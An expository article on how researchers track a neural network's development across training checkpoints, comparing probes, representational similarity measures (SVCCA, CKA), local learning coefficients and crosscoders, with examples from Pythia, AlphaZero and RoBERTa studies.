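# Probes, representational similarity, learning coefficients and crosscoders as ways to track how a neural network develops during training

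## What changes during training and what each method measures

A neural network starts training with random parameters and ends with parameters that let it add numbers, translate or finish a sentence. To find out what it learns in between and when, researchers save copies of the network at intervals and examine them. Some check each copy for specific information chosen in advance, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Others look for change without first choosing what to look for. They compare the network's internal activity across copies, measure the shape of the loss around each copy's parameters, or split the activity into many small components and follow each one through training.

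### Checkpoints, layers and representations

Training is a loop. At each step an optimisation algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a single number for how badly the network predicts them) and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower it. For a language model the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the task is to predict each token from those before it. If a network with parameters $w$ gives probability $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the token $y_i$ that in fact follows the context $x_i$, its loss over $N$ predictions is

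$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to this average, and a confident wrong one adds a great deal.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters $w_t$ at training step $t$. With it, anyone can run the network as it was at that step on any input.

A network passes each input through a stack of layers, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. Researchers fix a set of $n$ inputs (for a language model, usually $n$ token positions in some text), run checkpoint $t$ on them and collect the activations of layer $\ell$ in an $n \times d$ matrix $X_{\ell,t}$, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the representation of layer $\ell$ at checkpoint $t$. Because the inputs stay fixed, row 12 refers to the same input at every checkpoint, and any difference between $X_{\ell,1000}$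 and $X_{\ell,2000}$ comes from changes in the parameters.

The smallest model in Pythia, a public suite of language models described below, has 6 layers of 512 units and 154 checkpoints. Running 10,000 tokens through every checkpoint produces 924 of these matrices, which contain about 4.7 billion numbers in total, far too many to inspect directly.

### What the loss curve leaves out

The loss is the obvious summary, since every training run records it, but it is an average, so improvements on some tokens partly cancel declines on others. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that the appearance of a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on a curve that averages over many thousands of tokens. They also examined the loss token by token on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Within one short window of training, their model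 became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the passage. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Sharp changes can also be hidden in a smooth loss curve without cancelling each other out. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such a curve can be the sum of many abrupt drops that happen at different times. In one test, they trained a model to add two three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups matched the position of the digit that the model had to predict. The researchers then split each change in loss into contributions from separate directions in parameter space and grouped the examples again. This also recovered the skill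 of carrying a digit, which the loss curves of individual examples had not revealed.

A falling loss curve also doesn't show what the network has learned, or in what order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine models on 91 simple tasks and noted when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The models learned copying first, then string operations, and learned multistep arithmetic late. The order was similar across models (mean rank correlation 0.81), but not when thresholds were set relative to each model's best score. These tests score only the model's answers, so they cannot show which internal parts changed.

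The formation of the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, is an internal change large enough to show on the loss curve, and researchers understand its mechanism well. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position. The second head, in a later layer, uses this information to find a position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token at that position. For example, if "Durs" came before "leys" earlier in a text, the circuit makes "leys" more likely after the next "Durs". This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

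Olsson and colleagues found that such heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, their models became much better at using context. Loss at the 500th token of a text had been less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th, and this gap grew to about 0.4 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). The loss curve also showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither change. The causal evidence is strong for small models that consist only of attention layers, where removing these heads removed almost all of the ability to use context. For large models the evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues caution that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence when a model has only 15 saved checkpoints. The circuit is still a useful test case, because any method meant to detect internal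 change should detect it.

### Four methods and their inputs

A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a labelled property. If a probe can tell singular from plural nouns at step 4,000 but not at step 1,000, the activations have come to encode that distinction in a form the probe can use. The onset is the training step at which the probe's score first passes a stated threshold. The score depends heavily on the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% in one of the middle layers.

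Similarity measures score how alike two representations of the same inputs are. The representations may come from different layers, or from one layer at different checkpoints. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) drops the directions in which the activations hardly vary, then measures how strongly what remains of the two representations is correlated. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how far inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) tracks each layer's CKA across Pythia checkpoints. A low score between two checkpoints shows that the layer has reorganised its representation of these inputs, but not what changed.

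The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss near a checkpoint's parameters $w_t$, not the network's activations. Many small changes to the parameters often leave the loss unchanged. This is called degeneracy, and a lower LLC means more of it. To estimate the LLC, researchers sample parameters near $w_t$ and measure how much higher the loss is there than at $w_t$. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The paper used plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries to divide training into five stages. The induction circuit formed over the third and fourth.

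Crosscoders give the most detailed output. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of several checkpoints. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from many thousands. Each feature has one activation value per token, which all checkpoints share, and a separate output vector for each checkpoint. Researchers use the length of that vector, called the decoder norm, to measure how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, built crosscoders with up to 98,304 features for two Pythia models.

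| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a person decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations of a layer at one checkpoint, and a label for every input | A score for the labelled property; over many checkpoints, a curve and an onset | The property and its labels, the inputs, the layer, the type of probe, the onset threshold |
| SVCCA or CKA | Two sets of activations on the same inputs | A similarity score for the pair | The inputs, which layers and checkpoints to compare, and for SVCCA how much variance to keep |
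| LLC estimate | The parameters of one checkpoint, the loss function and data | One number per checkpoint; over many checkpoints, a curve whose plateaus mark off stages | The data, the sampler's settings (including how strongly the loss counts and how close to $w_t$ the samples stay), the rule for finding a plateau |
| Crosscoder | Activations of a layer from many checkpoints on the same text | A list of features, each with a decoder norm at every checkpoint | The text, the layer, the checkpoints, the number of features, the weight on sparsity |

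### What "label-free" means

Similarity measures, LLC estimates and crosscoders are label-free only in the sense that nobody has to annotate the inputs with the property under study. This matters most for properties that nobody thought to look for. Kangaslahti and colleagues make the same distinction between "top-down" work, which tracks a concept chosen in advance, and "bottom-up" work, which searches for whatever structure the training run contains.

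Label-free methods still depend on human choices. They all need inputs, and the choice of inputs limits what they can find. A CKA score computed on news articles may stay flat while the network reorganises how it represents computer code. Label-free methods may also need targets. An LLC estimate, for example, uses the loss, which is computed from correct answers. In a language model the text supplies these, since the correct answer is the next token. For an image classifier trained on annotated pictures, an LLC estimate based on the training loss would use those annotations, but it would need no labels for features such as edges or textures.

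Researchers have to interpret learning coefficients and crosscoder features after computing them. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to find where stages of training began and ended, but it did not show what the model learned in each stage. They found that the model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer sequences, and then the induction circuit, using separate measurements designed for each. Ge and colleagues named crosscoder features by looking at the passages that activated them most, and had a language model rate each feature's complexity from such passages. With a probe, the researcher chooses the meaning first, by labelling the data.

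### Open checkpoints and the limits on timing

Few academic groups can afford to train a large language model, so most of this research uses checkpoints that others have published. The standard source is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite released for this purpose, with 16 models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and half on a version of it without near-duplicates. Within each half, all the models received the same data in the same order, with 2,097,152 tokens per step and about 300 billion in all. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Users need some care with numerical precision. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025)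 reports running every Pythia model in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit arithmetic of the original training.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are the main alternative to Pythia. *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools to reconstruct the order of the training data, though *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) left the model out because checkpoints were missing at the time. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended the family to 32 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Smith and Hajishirzi, 2025) released the checkpoints and data from every stage of training for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. These runs are far longer than Pythia's and their models are closer to current practice, but they have far fewer checkpoints from early in training.

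A good deal happens at the start of training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models give to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise at or before about 100 million tokens, near step 48. Olmo 3 has no released checkpoint near that point, so they could not observe the same onset there. Their first trained checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model was step 1,000, or roughly 4.2 billion tokens, about forty times the 100 million tokens at which the rise was already visible in Pythia. This estimate uses the conversion in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which puts step 2,000 of that model at about 8.4 billion tokens. The first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter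 OLMo 2 is somewhat earlier, at 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026).

Pythia also has gaps between its checkpoints. If a score first passes its threshold at one checkpoint, the true crossing could be anywhere between that checkpoint and the one before. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the model trains on 2.1 billion tokens, which doubles its total training. The window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would correspond to about steps 1,190 to 2,380, though it may not carry over exactly because they studied different models. Pythia has only one checkpoint in that window. A change that took several hundred steps there would look like a jump, and two changes that happened one after the other could look simultaneous. The same caution applies to Ge and colleagues' finding that most features begin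 to form around step 1,000, since the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

Researchers often analyze only some of the available checkpoints to save computation. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, with only eight from step 47,000 onwards, or about one every 29 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model. That is enough to order skills that a model learns far apart in training, but not skills it learns between two consecutive checkpoints.

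More closely spaced checkpoints would still not show whether the timing of a change is typical of that kind of model or specific to one run. The original Pythia suite has a single run per size on each version of the data. All sizes see the data in the same order, so a change that appears at the same step in several of them may reflect the data used at that step. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more runs for each of five sizes, again with 154 checkpoints per run, so researchers can now check whether a change that begins at step 2,000 in one run does so again with a different random seed.

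## Probes: testing each checkpoint for a named property

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a language model starts to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe tests for grammatical number directly, and the results identify the training step and layer where it appears. With a label-free method, the researcher would still have to work out how the output relates to that property.

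### From labelled inputs to an onset

The researcher first defines the property precisely enough to label inputs. For subject number, they might write a few thousand sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and mark each one singular or plural, with equal numbers of both so that guessing scores 50%. They train the probe on some openings and test it on the rest. Openings that share a noun should all go in the same set, or the probe could pass the test by remembering that "keys" is plural. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) grouped their prompts this way in *Learning to Read Out*.

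Next, the researcher loads checkpoint $t$, freezes its parameters, runs every opening through it and stores the activations of layer $\ell$ at the last token. The usual probe is linear. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ax + b),$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The score on the held-out openings is $s(\ell, t)$. Repeating this for every layer and every checkpoint fills a grid, which for the smallest Pythia model takes 924 separate probes per property. From the grid the researcher can read off the onset in each layer and the best layer at each step, which is the one with the highest score.

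The probe's inputs, labels and training recipe stay the same for every checkpoint, so a change in score beyond random variation must come from a change in the activations. The threshold for counting a concept as present, however, is a convention. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) make this point in the longer preprint of the chess study described below, and they trust sharp jumps in the score more than the level it reaches.

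A network computes its activations from the input alone, so it cannot add information about grammatical number that the words did not contain. Training can only make the information easier to extract. Most researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful enough classifier could learn to compute the property from almost any activations that preserve the input, including those of an untrained network.

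### Accuracy, selectivity and description length

A probe's accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly, is easy to interpret but can be high before the network has learned anything. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports probes for two properties of geometric constraints in eight pretrained language models. For one property, the probes reached 0.718–0.739 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally. Probes on networks with random parameters reached 0.676–0.690, so pretraining added only about 0.05. A researcher with checkpoints can measure this baseline at step 0, and a probe's improvement over it is better evidence of learning than its margin over chance.

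A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe memorises. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

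Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could have reached its accuracy on the real tags largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

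The choice of score can change which layer looks best. With linear part-of-speech probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer. Similarly, if training made words easier to identify, accuracy could rise from one checkpoint to the next without any change in how the network encodes parts of speech.

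*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Control tasks are still used, however, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy.

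Some recent work uses a weaker control under the same name. *Decodable but Not Actionable* measures selectivity against shuffled labels, which follow no rule that could carry over to new inputs, so a probe trained on them should score at chance. For one of the paper's two properties, the reported figures imply a shuffled-label score of about 0.12, where chance is 0.125, while untrained networks scored roughly 0.5. Shuffled labels can expose errors in the test procedure, but they hardly correct for what a probe can extract from an untrained network.

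*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also measures how much data a probe needs. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a shared probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter.

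In their "online" version, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block, up to label $t_2$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $n = t_S$ labels have arrived. The total is the online codelength:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

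where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

An invented example uses two checkpoints and 1,600 sentence openings, each with a singular or plural subject. At both checkpoints, a probe trained on all 1,600 openings reaches 97% accuracy on a separate test set. For simplicity, the table assumes that the probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

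| Labels sent | Early checkpoint: probability of correct label | Bits | Late checkpoint: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.90 | 15 |
| 201–400 | 0.60 | 147 | 0.95 | 15 |
| 401–800 | 0.80 | 129 | 0.95 | 30 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.95 | 59 | 0.95 | 59 |
| Total | | 535 | | 219 |

Training a good probe takes 800 examples at the early checkpoint and 100 at the late one. An accuracy curve would be flat between the two checkpoints, but the codelength falls by more than half.

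Accuracy and codelength can give opposite results on real data. Voita and Titov used an MLP with two hidden layers to probe ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. Accuracy was higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), but codelength was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Codelength also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, which probed the first layer, replacing the trained weights above the embedding layer with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but increased codelength from 192 to 294 kilobits.

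Voita and Titov's schedule of blocks requires ten probes per layer instead of one. They compared layers and networks rather than successive checkpoints, and they cite Saphra and Lopez's conclusion that probes are unsuited to studying how a network learns.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most detailed record of named concepts across a training run comes from a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether its network still came to represent the concepts that human players use. The network takes in a position, passes it through 20 blocks of layers and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. The researchers trained it for a million steps.

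They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the side to move still has both bishops and 0 if not. They took some concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as king safety and mobility, and programmed 116 more. A computer could therefore label any number of positions. The positions came from human games and stayed the same at every checkpoint, even though AlphaZero's own games changed as it improved. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions and used a test set of 30,000.

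For each concept $c$, block $d$ and checkpoint, the researchers trained a linear or logistic probe $g_w$ on the block's activations $z^d$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_w(z^d),\, c(z^0)\big) + \lambda \lvert w \rvert,$$

where $z^0$ is the position and $\mathcal{L}$ the squared error. The penalty $\lambda\lvert w \rvert$ pushes most of the weights to zero, which limits what the probe can learn on its own. For yes-or-no concepts the score was accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. For the others it was $r^2$, the share of variance that the probe explains. The researchers drew the scores for each concept as a "what–when–where plot", with training step on one axis and depth on the other.

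Many concepts scored low in every block until about step 32,000. After that, scores rose steeply with depth through the early blocks and levelled off, typically after block 10. By step 64,000, Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, one of the most complex concepts, reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks. The plots include two baselines, the raw input at depth 0 and an untrained network at step 0. A second training run gave similar plots.

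Probe scores depended on the layer as much as on the checkpoint. The score for "the opponent threatens checkmate in one move" kept rising through the whole network. In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's measure of threats and for differences in piece count peaked early in the network and fell in later blocks, so probing only the last layer would have missed those peaks.

Two other kinds of evidence pointed to the same period. AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves between about steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, compared games played between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He judged that the network's estimates of piece value were crude at step 16,000 and solid at step 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between them.

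The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation included 12 positions in which it rated White too highly. In all of them, the players were partway through an exchange and White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because separate code follows exchanges to their end. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network, by contrast, has to look ahead slightly by itself.

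### Grammar before facts in RoBERTa

The early reference for language models is *Probing Across Time*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021). They retrained the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 205 gigabytes of text for a million steps. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones during the first 12,800, and ran five sets of tests on each.

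Only one of the five sets used probes in the sense of trained classifiers. These were linear classifiers that predicted linguistic annotations such as parts of speech, named entities and grammatical relations between words. The other four used the model's own predictions to test whether it preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, a sensible sentence to an absurd one, or the right word for the blank in a sentence such as "You can use [blank] to bathe your dog."

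Liu and colleagues measured how much training the model needed to come within 3% of the best result on each test. For the linguistic probes this took 20% of training, for the grammaticality tests 36%, and for most tests of facts and common sense more than half. The model never learned many of the reasoning tests, and its best score on one of them came before training started. The order stayed much the same when they trained new models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone.

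The gap between the linguistic probes and the factual tests partly reflects a difference in method, because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the factual tests were not. The grammaticality tests are a fairer comparison because they also used no trained classifier, and the model still passed them sooner than most of the factual ones. The study shows when the model acquired linguistic knowledge but not which layer represents it best, because each linguistic probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers. It also confirms that powerful probes can mislead. In a pilot study, MLP probes scored much higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa, in some cases close to the highest scores of all. Liu and colleagues concluded that such probes cannot show how the model acquires knowledge.

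### Information the network does not yet use

Because Liu and colleagues used two kinds of test, their study raises the question of how long a network can hold information before its answers reflect it. He and colleagues measured this delay in 2026 with probes at 32 checkpoints of Pythia models. A language model scores each candidate next token $v$ by multiplying its final hidden state $h$, the activations of the last layer, by a vector of weights $w_v$ for that token. The weights for all tokens form the readout, which the model also has to learn. If the hidden state at a later checkpoint is $h'$ and the token's weights are $w'_v$, the score has changed by

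$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v),$$

so a better answer may come from a better hidden state, a better readout or both.

At training step 1,000, Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model followed "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, the result was "are". In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, linear probes could distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's own readout, or that of any intermediate checkpoint, could do so. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

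The researchers then trained three small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner and hardly affected the final loss. The result supports their explanation, but they ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Early in training, a test of the model's answers may show when the readout develops, while a probe shows when the information itself appears.

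The delay can be much longer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* altered a model's activations and tested whether a probe, or the model itself, could identify where the change was. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time after 8.4 billion tokens of training, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6%. Part of the probe's early success came from the network's structure, because the probe already scored 37.2% at step 0.

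In these cases the model's answers eventually caught up, but other information may stay decodable without ever affecting the output. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from six Stockfish concepts. Material and space had clearly nonzero weights by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000, when their probe scores also rose. "Imbalance", a score for the combination of pieces each side has, kept a weight close to zero. Probes could read it from the early blocks but not from the last one, which suggests that the network did not use it directly to evaluate positions.

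A probe may also score highly by detecting a different property that correlates with the labelled one. McGrath and colleagues note in the preprint that held-out data cannot rule this out if the two properties are correlated there too. The standard remedy is to intervene by changing one property without the other, but many chess concepts cannot be changed separately on the board. Changing the activations themselves tests whether the network uses them, though it can push the network into states that never occur in normal play.

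### Properties without a label

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia checkpoints for "binding", the links a particular text sets up between items. Accuracy rose during training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the 160-million and 410-million models, it showed no reliable trend and ended at or below the baseline of one in six. Those two models may not encode the links, or they may encode them in a form a linear probe cannot detect. Lee and colleagues list several properties that networks arrange along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. The probe's label may also differ from the property the network encodes, as "black or white" did in Othello.

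Probes can also test only for properties that someone has thought to label. In AlphaZero, most scores levelled off or fell after the early blocks, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly covered what the early blocks compute. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argues that studying a machine through human concepts limits what people can discover in it. Its preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a search for concepts without labels. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted candidate concepts from its activations. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another network and that were new according to their analysis of human and AlphaZero games. To test whether people could understand and apply these concepts, they had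 four top grandmasters study example positions.

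## Representational similarity: comparing layers and checkpoints without labels

A useful measure of how much a layer has changed between two checkpoints should respond when the network reorganises its information, but ignore changes that the next layer could cancel by adjusting its weights. For example, it should ignore every activation doubling or two units swapping places. Subtracting one matrix of activations from the other doesn't work, because either of these changes would produce a large difference. SVCCA and CKA differ in which changes they ignore.

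### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each unit as the list of values it takes on the $n$ inputs, which is one column of the representation. A layer is then the space of all weighted sums of its columns, and the question is how far the spaces of two layers overlap. Take two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs, and shift each column so that its mean is zero. The calculation has three steps:

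1. Apply a singular value decomposition to $X$, which finds the directions in which the activations vary and orders them from most to least variance. Keep the smallest number of directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest. Do the same for $Y$.
2. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA finds one weighted sum of the directions from $X$ and one from $Y$ whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. The strength of that correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair before, and continues until the smaller set of directions runs out.
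3. Average the $m$ correlations, where $m$ is the number of directions in the smaller set:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i.$$

The average counts weak and strong directions equally, so the calculation first drops the weak ones. For example, two checkpoints might each have 200 directions, with 50 strong ones that agree perfectly and 150 that contain only weak, unrelated noise. With enough inputs, CCA alone would return 50 correlations near 1 and 150 near 0, for an average of about 0.25. If the noise makes up less than 1% of the variance, the first step removes it and the score rises to 1.

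Raghu and colleagues also found that a network can work with few of these directions. In an image classifier, they reduced a 512-unit layer to the 25 directions that matched best between two training runs, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

### Linear CKA and what each measure ignores

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as an alternative. For $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns, the linear version is

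$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator has a second form that explains what the score measures:

$$\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(XX^{\top})_{ij}\,(YY^{\top})_{ij}.$$

The entry $(XX^{\top})_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, so it measures how similar those inputs are in the first representation. The sum is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both representations. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

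| Change to one of the two representations | SVCCA score | Linear CKA score |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the activation space, or reordering the units | Same | Same |
| Multiplying every activation by one number | Same | Same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Same, provided the same directions survive the 99% cut | Different |

SVCCA and CKA respond differently to stretching. For example, a layer's activations might vary along two uncorrelated directions with equal variance. If activations along one direction have grown fivefold by a later checkpoint and those along the other are unchanged, SVCCA gives the two checkpoints a score of 1, while CKA gives $26/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{626})\approx 0.73$.

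Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore stretching. Raghu and colleagues favoured a measure that does. Stretching a layer's activations leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights shrink to match. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. First, they prove that any measure that ignores stretching gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Such a measure is therefore useless for a wide layer unless the researcher has a great many inputs. Second, gradient descent learns faster along directions with high variance, and networks that start from different random seeds end up with similar high-variance directions. The scale of a direction therefore carries information, which CCA discards. Linear CKA resembles a version of CCA that weights each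 direction by the variance it explains.

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9% of the time with the plain average of the correlations and 15.1% with the average of their squares, not much different from guessing. Changing the 99% cut did not help, and CCA without the cut did no better.

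This result did much to make CKA the usual choice, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls it a standard tool for analysing how training changes language models. But the evidence for preferring CKA is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, every measure passed, so the test did not favour CKA. The test also compares networks from separate training runs, whereas a study of development compares a network with an earlier version of itself, which is easier because each unit keeps its position in the network.

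### Lower layers settle first

For each layer $\ell$, researchers usually compute the similarity between its representation at step $t$ and its representation at the final step $T$:

$$s_\ell(t)=\mathrm{similarity}\big(X_{\ell,t},\,X_{\ell,T}\big).$$

Every curve ends at 1 because at step $T$ the layer is compared with itself. A layer whose curve comes close to 1 early in training has settled early.

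Raghu and colleagues did this for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10: a plain convolutional network and a residual network, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer at the end. In both networks, the layers closest to the input reached their final representation first and the others broadly followed in order, except for the very top layers. Lower layers also converged faster in a stacked LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text word by word) trained to model the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of English.

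The architecture also produced patterns in the grids. Normalisation layers had a similarity of almost 1 with the layer before them, because they do little more than rescale its output. The residual network's grid had stripes where skip connections carried earlier activations forward.

Raghu and colleagues used their finding to train networks with less computation. Their method, Freeze Training, stops updating layers one at a time at regular intervals, from the lowest up. In a ten-layer network, for example, the third layer would freeze 30% of the way through training. For the residual network, they froze whole blocks at a time. The reduction in computation depends on freezing the lowest layers first, because training computes gradients from the output back towards the input and can stop before the frozen layers. In averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the method reduced computation and appeared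 to improve accuracy on new images.

### The same order in language models

*Tending Towards Stability* repeats the comparison with linear CKA for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The study compares each part's output at each checkpoint with its output at the end of training. The residual stream would be less informative about a single layer because it also contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

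At every model size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. Larger models also settled faster. After 20% of training, the average score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. The difference came mostly from the later layers, more of which settled early in the large models. In the small models, the later layers reached their final state only near the end of training.

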